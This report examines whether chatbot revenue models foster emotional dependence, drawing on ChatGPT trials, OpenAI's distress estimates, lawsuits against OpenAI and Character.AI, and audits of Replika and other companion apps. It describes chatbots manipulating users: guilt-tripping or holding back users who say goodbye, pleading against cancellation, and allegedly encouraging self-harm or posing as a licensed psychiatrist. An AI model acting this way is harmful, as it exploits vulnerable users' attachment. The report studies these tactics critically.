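For the second study, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and gave them ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The 981 who finished received $100 each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a voice with a neutral and professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging personality. They also randomly assigned them a daily personal topic (such as their most treasured memory), a daily practical topic (such as budgeting) or no set topic. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 finishers.

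Participants answered standard questionnaires on four outcomes. Higher scores mean more of each.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1 to 4 | Start of the study |
| Social contact with people | LSNS-6 | 0 to 5 | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | ADS-9 | 1 to 5 | End of the first week |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | PCUS | 1 to 5 | End of the first week |

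The revised report on the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. With about 327 people using each of the three modes, a simple comparison of two modes had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations. The trial could easily have missed smaller effects. It could also have missed a rise in dependence during the first week, before anyone measured it.

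Phang and colleagues gave a different impression in their earlier summary. They reported that voice users ended the month less lonely and less dependent than text users, and that people assigned personal topics ended it lonelier but less dependent than people with no set topic. Those comparisons controlled for how long participants had used ChatGPT, which the assigned condition may have changed. If an engaging voice made people talk for twice as long, and the extra talking made them lonelier, comparing voice and text users who had talked for equally long would leave out that harm.

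Across all conditions, participants were less lonely after four weeks but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

The engaging voice was the closest this trial came to testing a product designed to hold attention. It expressed more emotion than the neutral voice, but users did not clearly respond with more emotion. This is mild evidence that a warmer personality does not quickly make people dependent. However, most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day. They also had not chosen their chatbot or, in most cases, their topic, whereas people who become dependent usually seek out the conversations.

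### Why heavy use may be a cause or a symptom

Some participants used ChatGPT far more than the study required. Fang and colleagues found that heavier voluntary use went with worse outcomes, whichever experimental condition people were in. By the end of the study, the heaviest users socialised less and reported more dependence and problematic use. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to use ChatGPT heavily, so these findings are only correlational.

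In Phang and colleagues' data, the correlation between time spent with ChatGPT and the change in socialising was −0.22, so differences in use statistically account for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Loneliness could therefore lead to heavy use, heavy use could lead to loneliness, or each could reinforce the other.

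The researchers still found the association after adjusting for how much people socialised at the start. This adjustment helps, but it cannot account for events during the month. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT every night, even if the chatbot had no part in the separation.

In a sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text chats. The trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, found no clear evidence of such a difference. People who want an emotional conversation apparently tend to choose voice, and people who are already struggling may likewise choose to spend more time with ChatGPT.

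### Whether talking to AI makes people prefer it

In later research on the same 981 participants, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that the daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from other people for discussing personal matters. This happened only when the conversations had become personal.

They also ran two experiments in which people first chose whether to discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a person. Participants were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The analysis covered 944 people who shared an experience, 529 of them with an AI, either GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both the AI and the human listeners were told to be supportive and empathetic.

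People rated AI support as better than human support only if they had chosen AI. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one later, even if they had originally asked for a person. A chatbot can therefore gain repeat users through a single supportive conversation that they had not wanted. This is not dependence, and some of those users may have found a good source of comfort. Many people in the studies expected a human listener to judge them more than an AI would, so a chatbot may also help people who would otherwise tell nobody.

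### Two weeks without AI assistants

The most direct evidence that ordinary chatbot use affects loneliness comes from a trial in which people stopped using AI assistants. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, one group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

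Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often and felt more supported. Their working time, emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, there was still a difference in loneliness of 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

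Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of these participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group wrote that they had asked relatives, friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. A chatbot may therefore leave people lonelier by answering such questions well, even if it doesn't flatter them or prolong the conversation. Funding the service through subscriptions instead of ads would not remove this effect.

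Zhao and colleagues found that stopping had about the same effect however much time people had been spending with AI each day, though the effect was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer overall. The finding on daily use supports the view that heavy daily use is partly a symptom of loneliness, because the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping if their use were the main cause. However, participants estimated their own hours, and the study accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those most attached to it.

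The results also call for caution because participants knew which group they were in, and those giving up AI for two weeks may have expected, or felt expected, to see more people. Only 74% of the one-day group answered the final survey during the trial, compared with 86% of the two-week group. The researchers allowed for missing answers in their analysis and got similar results from an alternative method, but no such method can fully correct for people who drop out because of how they feel.

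*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on social health or relationships after 21 days of chatting with Replika, compared with playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, and that the study had only 183 participants. A study of that size could not reliably detect an effect as small as the one in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

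### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Trials of a few hundred people are also poorly suited to finding rare and severe problems. OpenAI has far more data, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who showed signs of such problems in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month.

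| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so the numbers cannot be added up. If different people show a sign in different weeks, its yearly total could be much higher than the weekly figure. If the shares had stayed the same until December 2026, when ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about 840,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million would have shown heightened attachment. But the shares may well have changed as the models and their users changed.

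To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, checked them with outside clinicians and searched ChatGPT's traffic for matches. Its definition of emotional reliance covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to what psychologists might assess as emotional dependence, but OpenAI inferred it from messages without interviewing the users.

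OpenAI compares the difficulty to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and more than 40% of those flags would be false alarms. (Apart from the 0.07%, these figures are invented.) The true number could also be higher than the estimate, because some people in trouble never mention it to ChatGPT or express it in ways the system misses.

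The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. Any service with 800 million weekly users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal for other reasons. To measure ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people from before they started using it.

OpenAI published the estimates alongside an update to GPT-5 that it said had cut undesired responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. On a set of difficult test conversations, the new version gave acceptable answers 97% of the time, up from 50% for the version released in August 2025. Clinicians working with OpenAI also found that the new version gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in such conversations. The company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

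This was a real change of practice, made in the same month that an internal memo called for more daily users. However, the tests measure only the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not their effect on users. A user may get an excellent reply about the value of friends and still keep talking to ChatGPT instead of calling one. OpenAI could check for this and report whether users who showed signs of attachment later became less attached.

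### The lawsuits over ChatGPT's design

In an investigation for the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Their reporting gives some idea of what happened in these cases, but the count can't be used to estimate how common such crises are, because reporters learn mainly of cases that families, lawyers or the users themselves tell them about.

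In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November and said that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help.

Seven more suits followed in California in early November 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The plaintiffs allege negligence, wrongful death, assisted suicide and product liability, and argue that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safeguards. They want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and alert a user's emergency contact when the user expresses suicidal thoughts. In a separate case, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman alleges that ChatGPT contributed to her son's delusions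 before a murder-suicide. OpenAI expressed sorrow and said it was working on safety improvements.

All of these complaints concern events before ChatGPT carried ads. If the plaintiffs prove their claims, they will have shown that a chatbot without ads can cause very serious harm. That would not necessarily show that the company's wish to retain users led to the harm, since a company can also release an unsafe product through haste or poor testing.

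In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and emotional dependence. The recipients included Meta, which depends on advertising, and Anthropic and Replika, which do not. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that OpenAI has denied any connection between its products and the Florida allegations, which include a role in a 2025 university shooting.

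On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They claim that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, misled the public about its safety and created a public nuisance, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Several of the complaints focus on children. The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how the chatbot works. They also want to recover profits that OpenAI allegedly made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

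Arizona makes the most specific claim about engagement. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Attorney General Kris Mayes alleges that OpenAI "engineered ChatGPT to maximize compulsive use among minors". She blames both manipulative design and a trained tendency to agree that overwhelms the safeguards. To prove that pressure to retain users shaped the design, Arizona would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff intended.

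OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* The company also offered to work with states on "realistic" AI policies. When Geo News reported on the suits in mid-October 2026, the states had not proved their allegations in court, and OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits.

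Like the researchers, the plaintiffs have to separate cause from effect, because a person who was already ill may have used ChatGPT heavily as a result. But a court can examine one person's messages and medical history in more detail than a survey can, and it can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents. Those documents could show whether the company knew its choices would harm users and made them anyway to keep people coming back.

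## Replika and paid companionship

Most people use ChatGPT for practical help, and some of them become attached to it. In Replika, a companion app that the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, attachment is central to the product. Replika earns money mainly from subscriptions, so even without ads, Luka earns more if users pay more or stay subscribed longer because they depend on their companion.

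### What subscribers pay for

Replika is a freemium service. In December 2026, the price listing *Replika AI Companion* described a free tier of around 100 messages, one short voice call and a few "selfies" (pictures of the companion). The Plus tier, at $79.99 a year, offered unlimited chat and full memory. Max, at $89.99, added more calls and selfies.

Earlier in the year the paid tiers were called Pro, Ultra and Platinum, according to eesel AI's *Replika AI pricing 2026*. Prices then appeared only inside the app and varied by region and promotion. Replika's help pages promoted Ultra as a way to deepen the "emotional connection" with a companion that was more expressive and let users save memories. People can therefore start a relationship on the free tier, but they have to pay for a companion that talks without limit and remembers them well.

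Few Replika users pay for it. *KI-Companion-Apps 2026*, a German magazine article, reports over 40 million registered users and about 500,000 subscribers, without giving a source. If those figures are right, little more than 1% of registered users are paying. *Strengthening Bonds Or Selling Solitude?* (Jain, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Appfigures that put spending on all companion apps at about $221 million by July 2025, or roughly a dollar per download. These businesses depend on a small minority of users, probably those who care most about their companions.

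*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines how the apps win over that minority. The researchers signed up to five of the apps as new users in November 2025 and later subscribed. They recorded "dark patterns", which are interface features that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether intentionally or not. In Replika, the companion's animated figure stands in the background of the subscription screens and reacts warmly when the user buys things for it. The app gives users virtual currency for opening it each day and raises the "level" of the relationship when they do certain things. It also shows the companion's diary, where some entries seem to invite the user to confide more.

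Rauh and colleagues counted 26 cases of missing or misleading information in Replika and 24 of skewed or restricted choices, the highest count of any app in each category. HiWaifu, which plays an unskippable video ad every time the user opens a chat, had 35 such cases in total, and Replika had 50. The counts don't measure harm, and an app with more screens has more places for dark patterns, but they don't suggest that the app with the most intrusive ads treated its users worst.

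Some users have reported cruder sales methods. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika's app-store reviews, quotes one complaint that the chatbot opened by trying to sell a $110 subscription "to view its nudes".

The Mozilla Foundation's privacy review *Replika* found that the company could share and possibly sell some personal information for targeted ads unless users opted out. The company's October 2026 privacy policy rules out using the content of conversations for this. Any income from sharing personal information would depend little on how long users talk, so it gives Replika much less reason to prolong conversations than ads in the chat would.

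### The break with OpenAI

OpenAI's staff first argued about emotional dependence in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, because of Replika. The app ran on OpenAI's language model, and its use was growing rapidly during the pandemic. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common.

Replika then began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings, according to Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI. His colleague Gretchen Krueger tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

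OpenAI staff debated in memos and on Slack whether to let Replika use the model. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger later said that some of the harm chatbots did to users had been foreseen.

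The users' distress shows how a price can pressure someone who is already attached. Someone deciding whether to try a new app can compare it with others and walk away, while these users already relied on a companion and had to pay or lose part of it. Replika may have introduced the charge only to cover its costs, but it was asking for payment from people who found it painful to refuse.

### The removal of erotic role-play

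In early February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in the country because of risks to children. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, so subscribers lost a feature they had paid for.

A Harvard Business School team led by Julian De Freitas used the sudden change as a natural experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. The researchers attribute the upset to "identity discontinuity", the feeling that the companion was no longer the same individual.

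*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), citing the Harvard research, reports that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose fivefold after the update, from 0.13% to 0.65%. Landes, in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots*, cites a different analysis, of 54,861 posts, in which the share of negative posts about Replika rose from 13% to 38% after a major change to the model. In ChatGPT communities the share rose from 20% to 33%, so users of a general assistant also reacted badly to such changes. Both analyses count posts by people who chose to write on Reddit, and upset users have more reason to write.

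These customers' grief at losing a companion shows how little choice they had. They could cancel, but no other company could sell them the same companion with the same shared history. Their grief doesn't prove that the companion was bad for anyone, since people also grieve for good friends.

Replika later offered some users who had joined before 1 February 2023 limited access to earlier versions of the model. The company had a commercial reason to do so, since these users had known the old companion and were probably among the most likely to cancel. Its managers may also have felt they owed something to users who were suffering. OpenAI made a similar choice in 2025 when it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers only.

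The Italian case continued for two more years. In its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), decision number 232 of that year, the Garante ruled against Luka under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, fined it €5 million and ordered it to comply. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* explains that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its various uses of personal data and its privacy policy was vague. Luka also had no system for checking users' ages, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Luka challenged the decision in court, and the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company trains its model.

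The fine was for how Luka handled data and failed to keep children out, and did not concern whether Replika makes adults dependent. American attorneys general came closer to that question when they wrote to Replika and other AI companies in December 2025, but they sent a warning rather than a formal complaint.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

If pressure to retain users shapes chatbots, its effects should be easiest to see when someone is about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how conversations end, starting with whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Users did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so an app that responds to them manipulatively mainly reaches its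 most engaged users.

For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user of six popular companion apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times for each app, and two people sorted the replies. Revenue models are given as the paper described them at the time of the study.

| App | Carried ads | Sold premium add-ons | Manipulative replies |
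|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. The average including Flourish is 31%. In a talk with the same title as the paper, De Freitas (2026) gave the share as "over one-third".

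The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21%, the companion implied that it would suffer if abandoned, and in 20% it pressed the user to answer a question. In 16%, it hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, and in 13% it acted or spoke as if the user could not leave without its permission. It ignored the goodbye in 3%. Some replies used more than one tactic.

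The table gives the business-model hypothesis some support, because the two worst apps carried ads. The three apps with ads averaged 43%, and the two that only sold add-ons averaged 29%. But Chai had ads and did better than Replika, and five apps are far too few to separate the effect of revenue from the apps' other differences. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, for example, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have been designed as possessive lovers.

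Replika and Character.AI had no ads, yet they tried to keep users from leaving in more than a quarter of goodbyes. Flourish never did in 200 tests, though its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. It had neither ads nor add-ons and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. The researchers chose it as a contrast because they expected it to behave well. Its result shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave, but doesn't show that its finances are the reason.

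### Whether the tactics work

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then had to send a goodbye message. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

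In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these lines and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The last column of the table comes from their answers.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
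| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The hint worked best, raising the number of messages more than fourteenfold, although it kept people for only 82 extra seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative line. In 75% of these, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely.

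In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. The trick evidently works without a relationship, so its success is not a sign of emotional dependence.

These experiments have several weaknesses. The researchers told participants to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to keep chatting. The neutral reply gave them nothing to respond to. An innocent question, such as what the person was doing that evening, might have kept people nearly as long, but the experiments didn't test one. They measured how many minutes people stayed, and nobody has tested whether a manipulative goodbye affects subscription renewals.

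The best available clue is in the last column, where readers said they would be much more likely to leave an app whose companion grabbed or begged them. The hint and the complaint about leaving too soon made no significant difference. A company that depends on renewals therefore has a reason to remove the needy lines but not the subtle ones. De Freitas reported in his 2026 talk that curiosity was less likely to keep people chatting if they noticed the manipulation, which gives a company another reason to be subtle.

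Yet about a third of the manipulative replies in the audit used the tactics that put people off most. A product team carefully maximising renewals would be unlikely to choose those tactics. The models may have learned to be clingy from romantic fiction and role-play, or from users who rated clingy replies highly, and the companies may not have looked closely enough to remove the behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from training, from written instructions or from neither.

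### Absence and cancellation

Companion apps also respond when someone stays away or wants to quit. All five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues nudged people to return regularly, for instance by sending messages or expressing worry after an absence. When the researchers wrote that they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Replika's companion asked "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" Nomi's begged the user not to go and said it would miss them deeply. In ad-funded HiWaifu, the character sounded a little hurt and then walked away. This is only one reply from each app, but pleading makes most sense for an app whose income from a user ends when they cancel.

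For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. One had used Replika for support while preparing for an exam and decided to delete it afterwards. She said her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

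Chen and Hiniker connect such behaviour with the companies' need for profit. However, a student whose companion was ChatGPT described something similar. When he said he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The study can't show whether apps that sell companionship do this more than general assistants, because the researchers recruited only people who'd had such relationships, and most of them used different products.

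### Evidence that companions help

Many users say companion apps help them, which makes the apps harder to judge. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarises an analysis of 582 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021. People said the companion comforted them in distress and encouraged them to try new things, and some told it secrets they had told no human. The posts also contained signs of emotional dependence, often in the form of users feeling that Replika had needs they had a duty to meet.

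In an earlier experimental study, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people less lonely because they felt heard. In one part, participants talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. A week is too short to show whether the relief lasts or whether people start to see less of their friends. The researchers also didn't need participants to renew a subscription, so the result may not apply to a commercial app that sells upgrades and pressures users to stay when they try to leave.

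Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika found no significant social effect, but it tested ordinary volunteers, and the benefit may be concentrated among people in trouble. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites research suggesting that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. These findings deserve weight, but someone who credits an app with getting them through a crisis can't know how they would have managed without it. Most people who got nothing from the app have also stopped using it by the time researchers ask.

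The same person can also both benefit from a companion and depend on it. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study, who is autistic, thought the $40 he paid was worth it because his companion on the app Kindroid helped his mental health. He had also tried to leave Kindroid and gone back because the characters seemed so alive. The company can't tell from his payments alone whether he keeps paying because the app helps him or because he finds it hard to leave.

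### Whether a subscription rewards dependence

Replika gains from users' attachment even if they don't chat more. Attached users have more reason to renew, and they may pay more for features that deepen the relationship, such as better memory. The saved memories then make it harder to leave, since cancelling means losing part of what the companion knows.

Suppose 40% of ordinary Plus subscribers and 60% of strongly attached ones renew each year (these rates are invented for illustration). At $79.99 a year, an ordinary subscriber pays about $133 in total on average, and an attached one about $200. The attached subscriber brings in about $67 more, before serving costs, even if they send no more messages than anyone else.

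An app funded by ads would earn nothing extra from that user. If it made a profit of 1 cent a message, it would need about 6,700 additional messages to gain $67, or seven a day for two and a half years. In this sense, a subscription rewards dependence more directly, because the company makes money when the user is unwilling to leave.

The comparison changes for people who talk to a companion all day. Someone who sent 50 extra messages a day would bring the ad-funded app about $180 a year. At the same serving cost of 1 cent a message, those messages would also cost Replika about $180, more than twice the price of a Plus subscription. Replika profits most from users who would hate to lose their companion but talk to it only briefly, while an ad-funded app would profit most from dependent users who talk to it all day, if its ads sold for enough.

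## Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI, another companion app, attracted millions of users, many of them teenagers, who talked with its chatbots for hours and mostly paid nothing. It is a mixed case for the business-model hypothesis because it carried no ads until mid-2025 and sold both ads and subscriptions after that.

### Characters made by users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas) founded Character.AI in November 2021 after leaving Google. According to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, users of the app can give a character a name, a voice, a description and a greeting, then publish it for others to talk to. Ta Nea's *Character.AI* (2026) mentions Socrates, Hamlet and heroes from Harry Potter, as well as characters who help with languages or job interviews. The role-play has no natural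 end.

This design makes it harder to say who is responsible for a reply. If a user has written a character as a jealous lover, replies begging someone to stay may follow from that description. But the company chooses the model, decides which characters to remove and controls how easily people find the rest. Popular characters also attract other users, which can give even a subscription platform a reason to keep harmful material.

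Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Like OpenAI, it needed a growing audience to justify its valuation. Futurism reports that the company and its investors also promoted it as a "closed-loop" AI maker, which could use people's conversations to improve its own models. Training on those conversations could teach a model to hold attention even without advertisers, but that description is not evidence of what the company rewarded in training.

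The paid tier, c.ai+, costs $9.99 a month, according to the investment research firm Sacra. The company began showing ads in the app in mid-2025 and selling paid extras in early 2026, according to court documents cited in Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026). Sacra describes ads in the app's social feed, beside users' AI-generated content. By May 2026, users were complaining of ads everywhere, according to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*.

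### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, more than a year before the ads began. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. According to her lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026).

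Garcia alleged that Character.AI had failed to prevent a relationship that made her son withdraw from his family, and that it had not responded adequately when he wrote about harming himself. According to court documents, the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it moments before he died (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Google became a defendant because of its ties to Character.AI's founders, whom it rehired in 2024 under a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Google has said it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

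The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge, Anne Conway, said she was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She also let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product, but only over its design, such as a missing age check, and not over the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling did not establish that any defect existed, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

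In June, the company sought permission to appeal immediately, arguing that its users had a right to receive information from AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). In January 2026, before a trial could decide either question, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. HWSW's *Megállapodott a Character.AI a pereskedő családokkal* notes that the settlements avoided a precedent on whether companies are liable for what their models write.

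Kentucky sued the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first case of this kind by a state. Pennsylvania sued in May. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the state alleged that a chatbot had claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed there and had given a fake licence number.

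### Features that the complaints blame

Several plaintiffs object to how human the characters seem. Garcia alleged in her complaint that the chatbot presented itself as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult romantic partner, and so encouraged extreme emotional dependence, according to IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The company has since added a notice telling users they are not talking to a real person. A notice can correct a misunderstanding, but people also become attached to characters they know are artificial, and the psychiatrist character in the Pennsylvania case shows that a character may contradict the notice.

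According to the complaints, characters also drew users back into the conversation, as in the message to "come home". After Garcia sued, the company said it would notify users who had spent an hour on the app. A notification might interrupt a long session, but it doesn't change what a character writes when someone tries to leave. The Harvard audit of goodbyes found that Character.AI's characters often tried to keep people from leaving, even before the app had ads. Repeating the audit now would show whether that has changed, although the company has since changed its models and excluded minors as well as introducing ads.

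Garcia also said that the company neither told her about her son's suicidal thoughts nor offered him help. This alleged failure may have had nothing to do with retaining users. The company responded with a pop-up that directs people to a suicide-prevention line when they use certain phrases.

Kentucky makes the broadest allegation about motive. Its Attorney General says the characters, some of them based on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, were designed to entice children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". Users made many of these characters themselves, so the state would need to show what the company did to promote them or why it left them up. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that Character.AI said it had removed Disney characters after Disney demanded this in September 2025.

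A less redacted version of Kentucky's complaint, made public in October 2026, describes conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, in which chatbots encouraged self-harm. One called a user a "whale" and told them to starve. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour, but one reporter's test after the company had added safeguards is weak evidence of how the app behaved in 2025. Insults are also the opposite of flattery, and they may come from a model that stays in character even when this harms the user. That would be a failing of role-play that neither ads nor subscriptions explain well.

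Common Sense Media and a Stanford mental health laboratory advised against letting minors use AI companions in an April 2025 risk assessment, according to UNIAN's *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів*. Their advice also predates the ads.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these conversations to two hours a day, and would lower the limit over time. Fortune (2025) reported that teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters, and that a new system would estimate users' ages. The company said it was acting partly because of questions from regulators.

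Child-safety campaigners praised the decision, while others doubted that the age checks would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The company gave up this audience only a few months after it had started selling ads, which young users could also have viewed. It apparently decided that the legal risk outweighed the value of keeping them.

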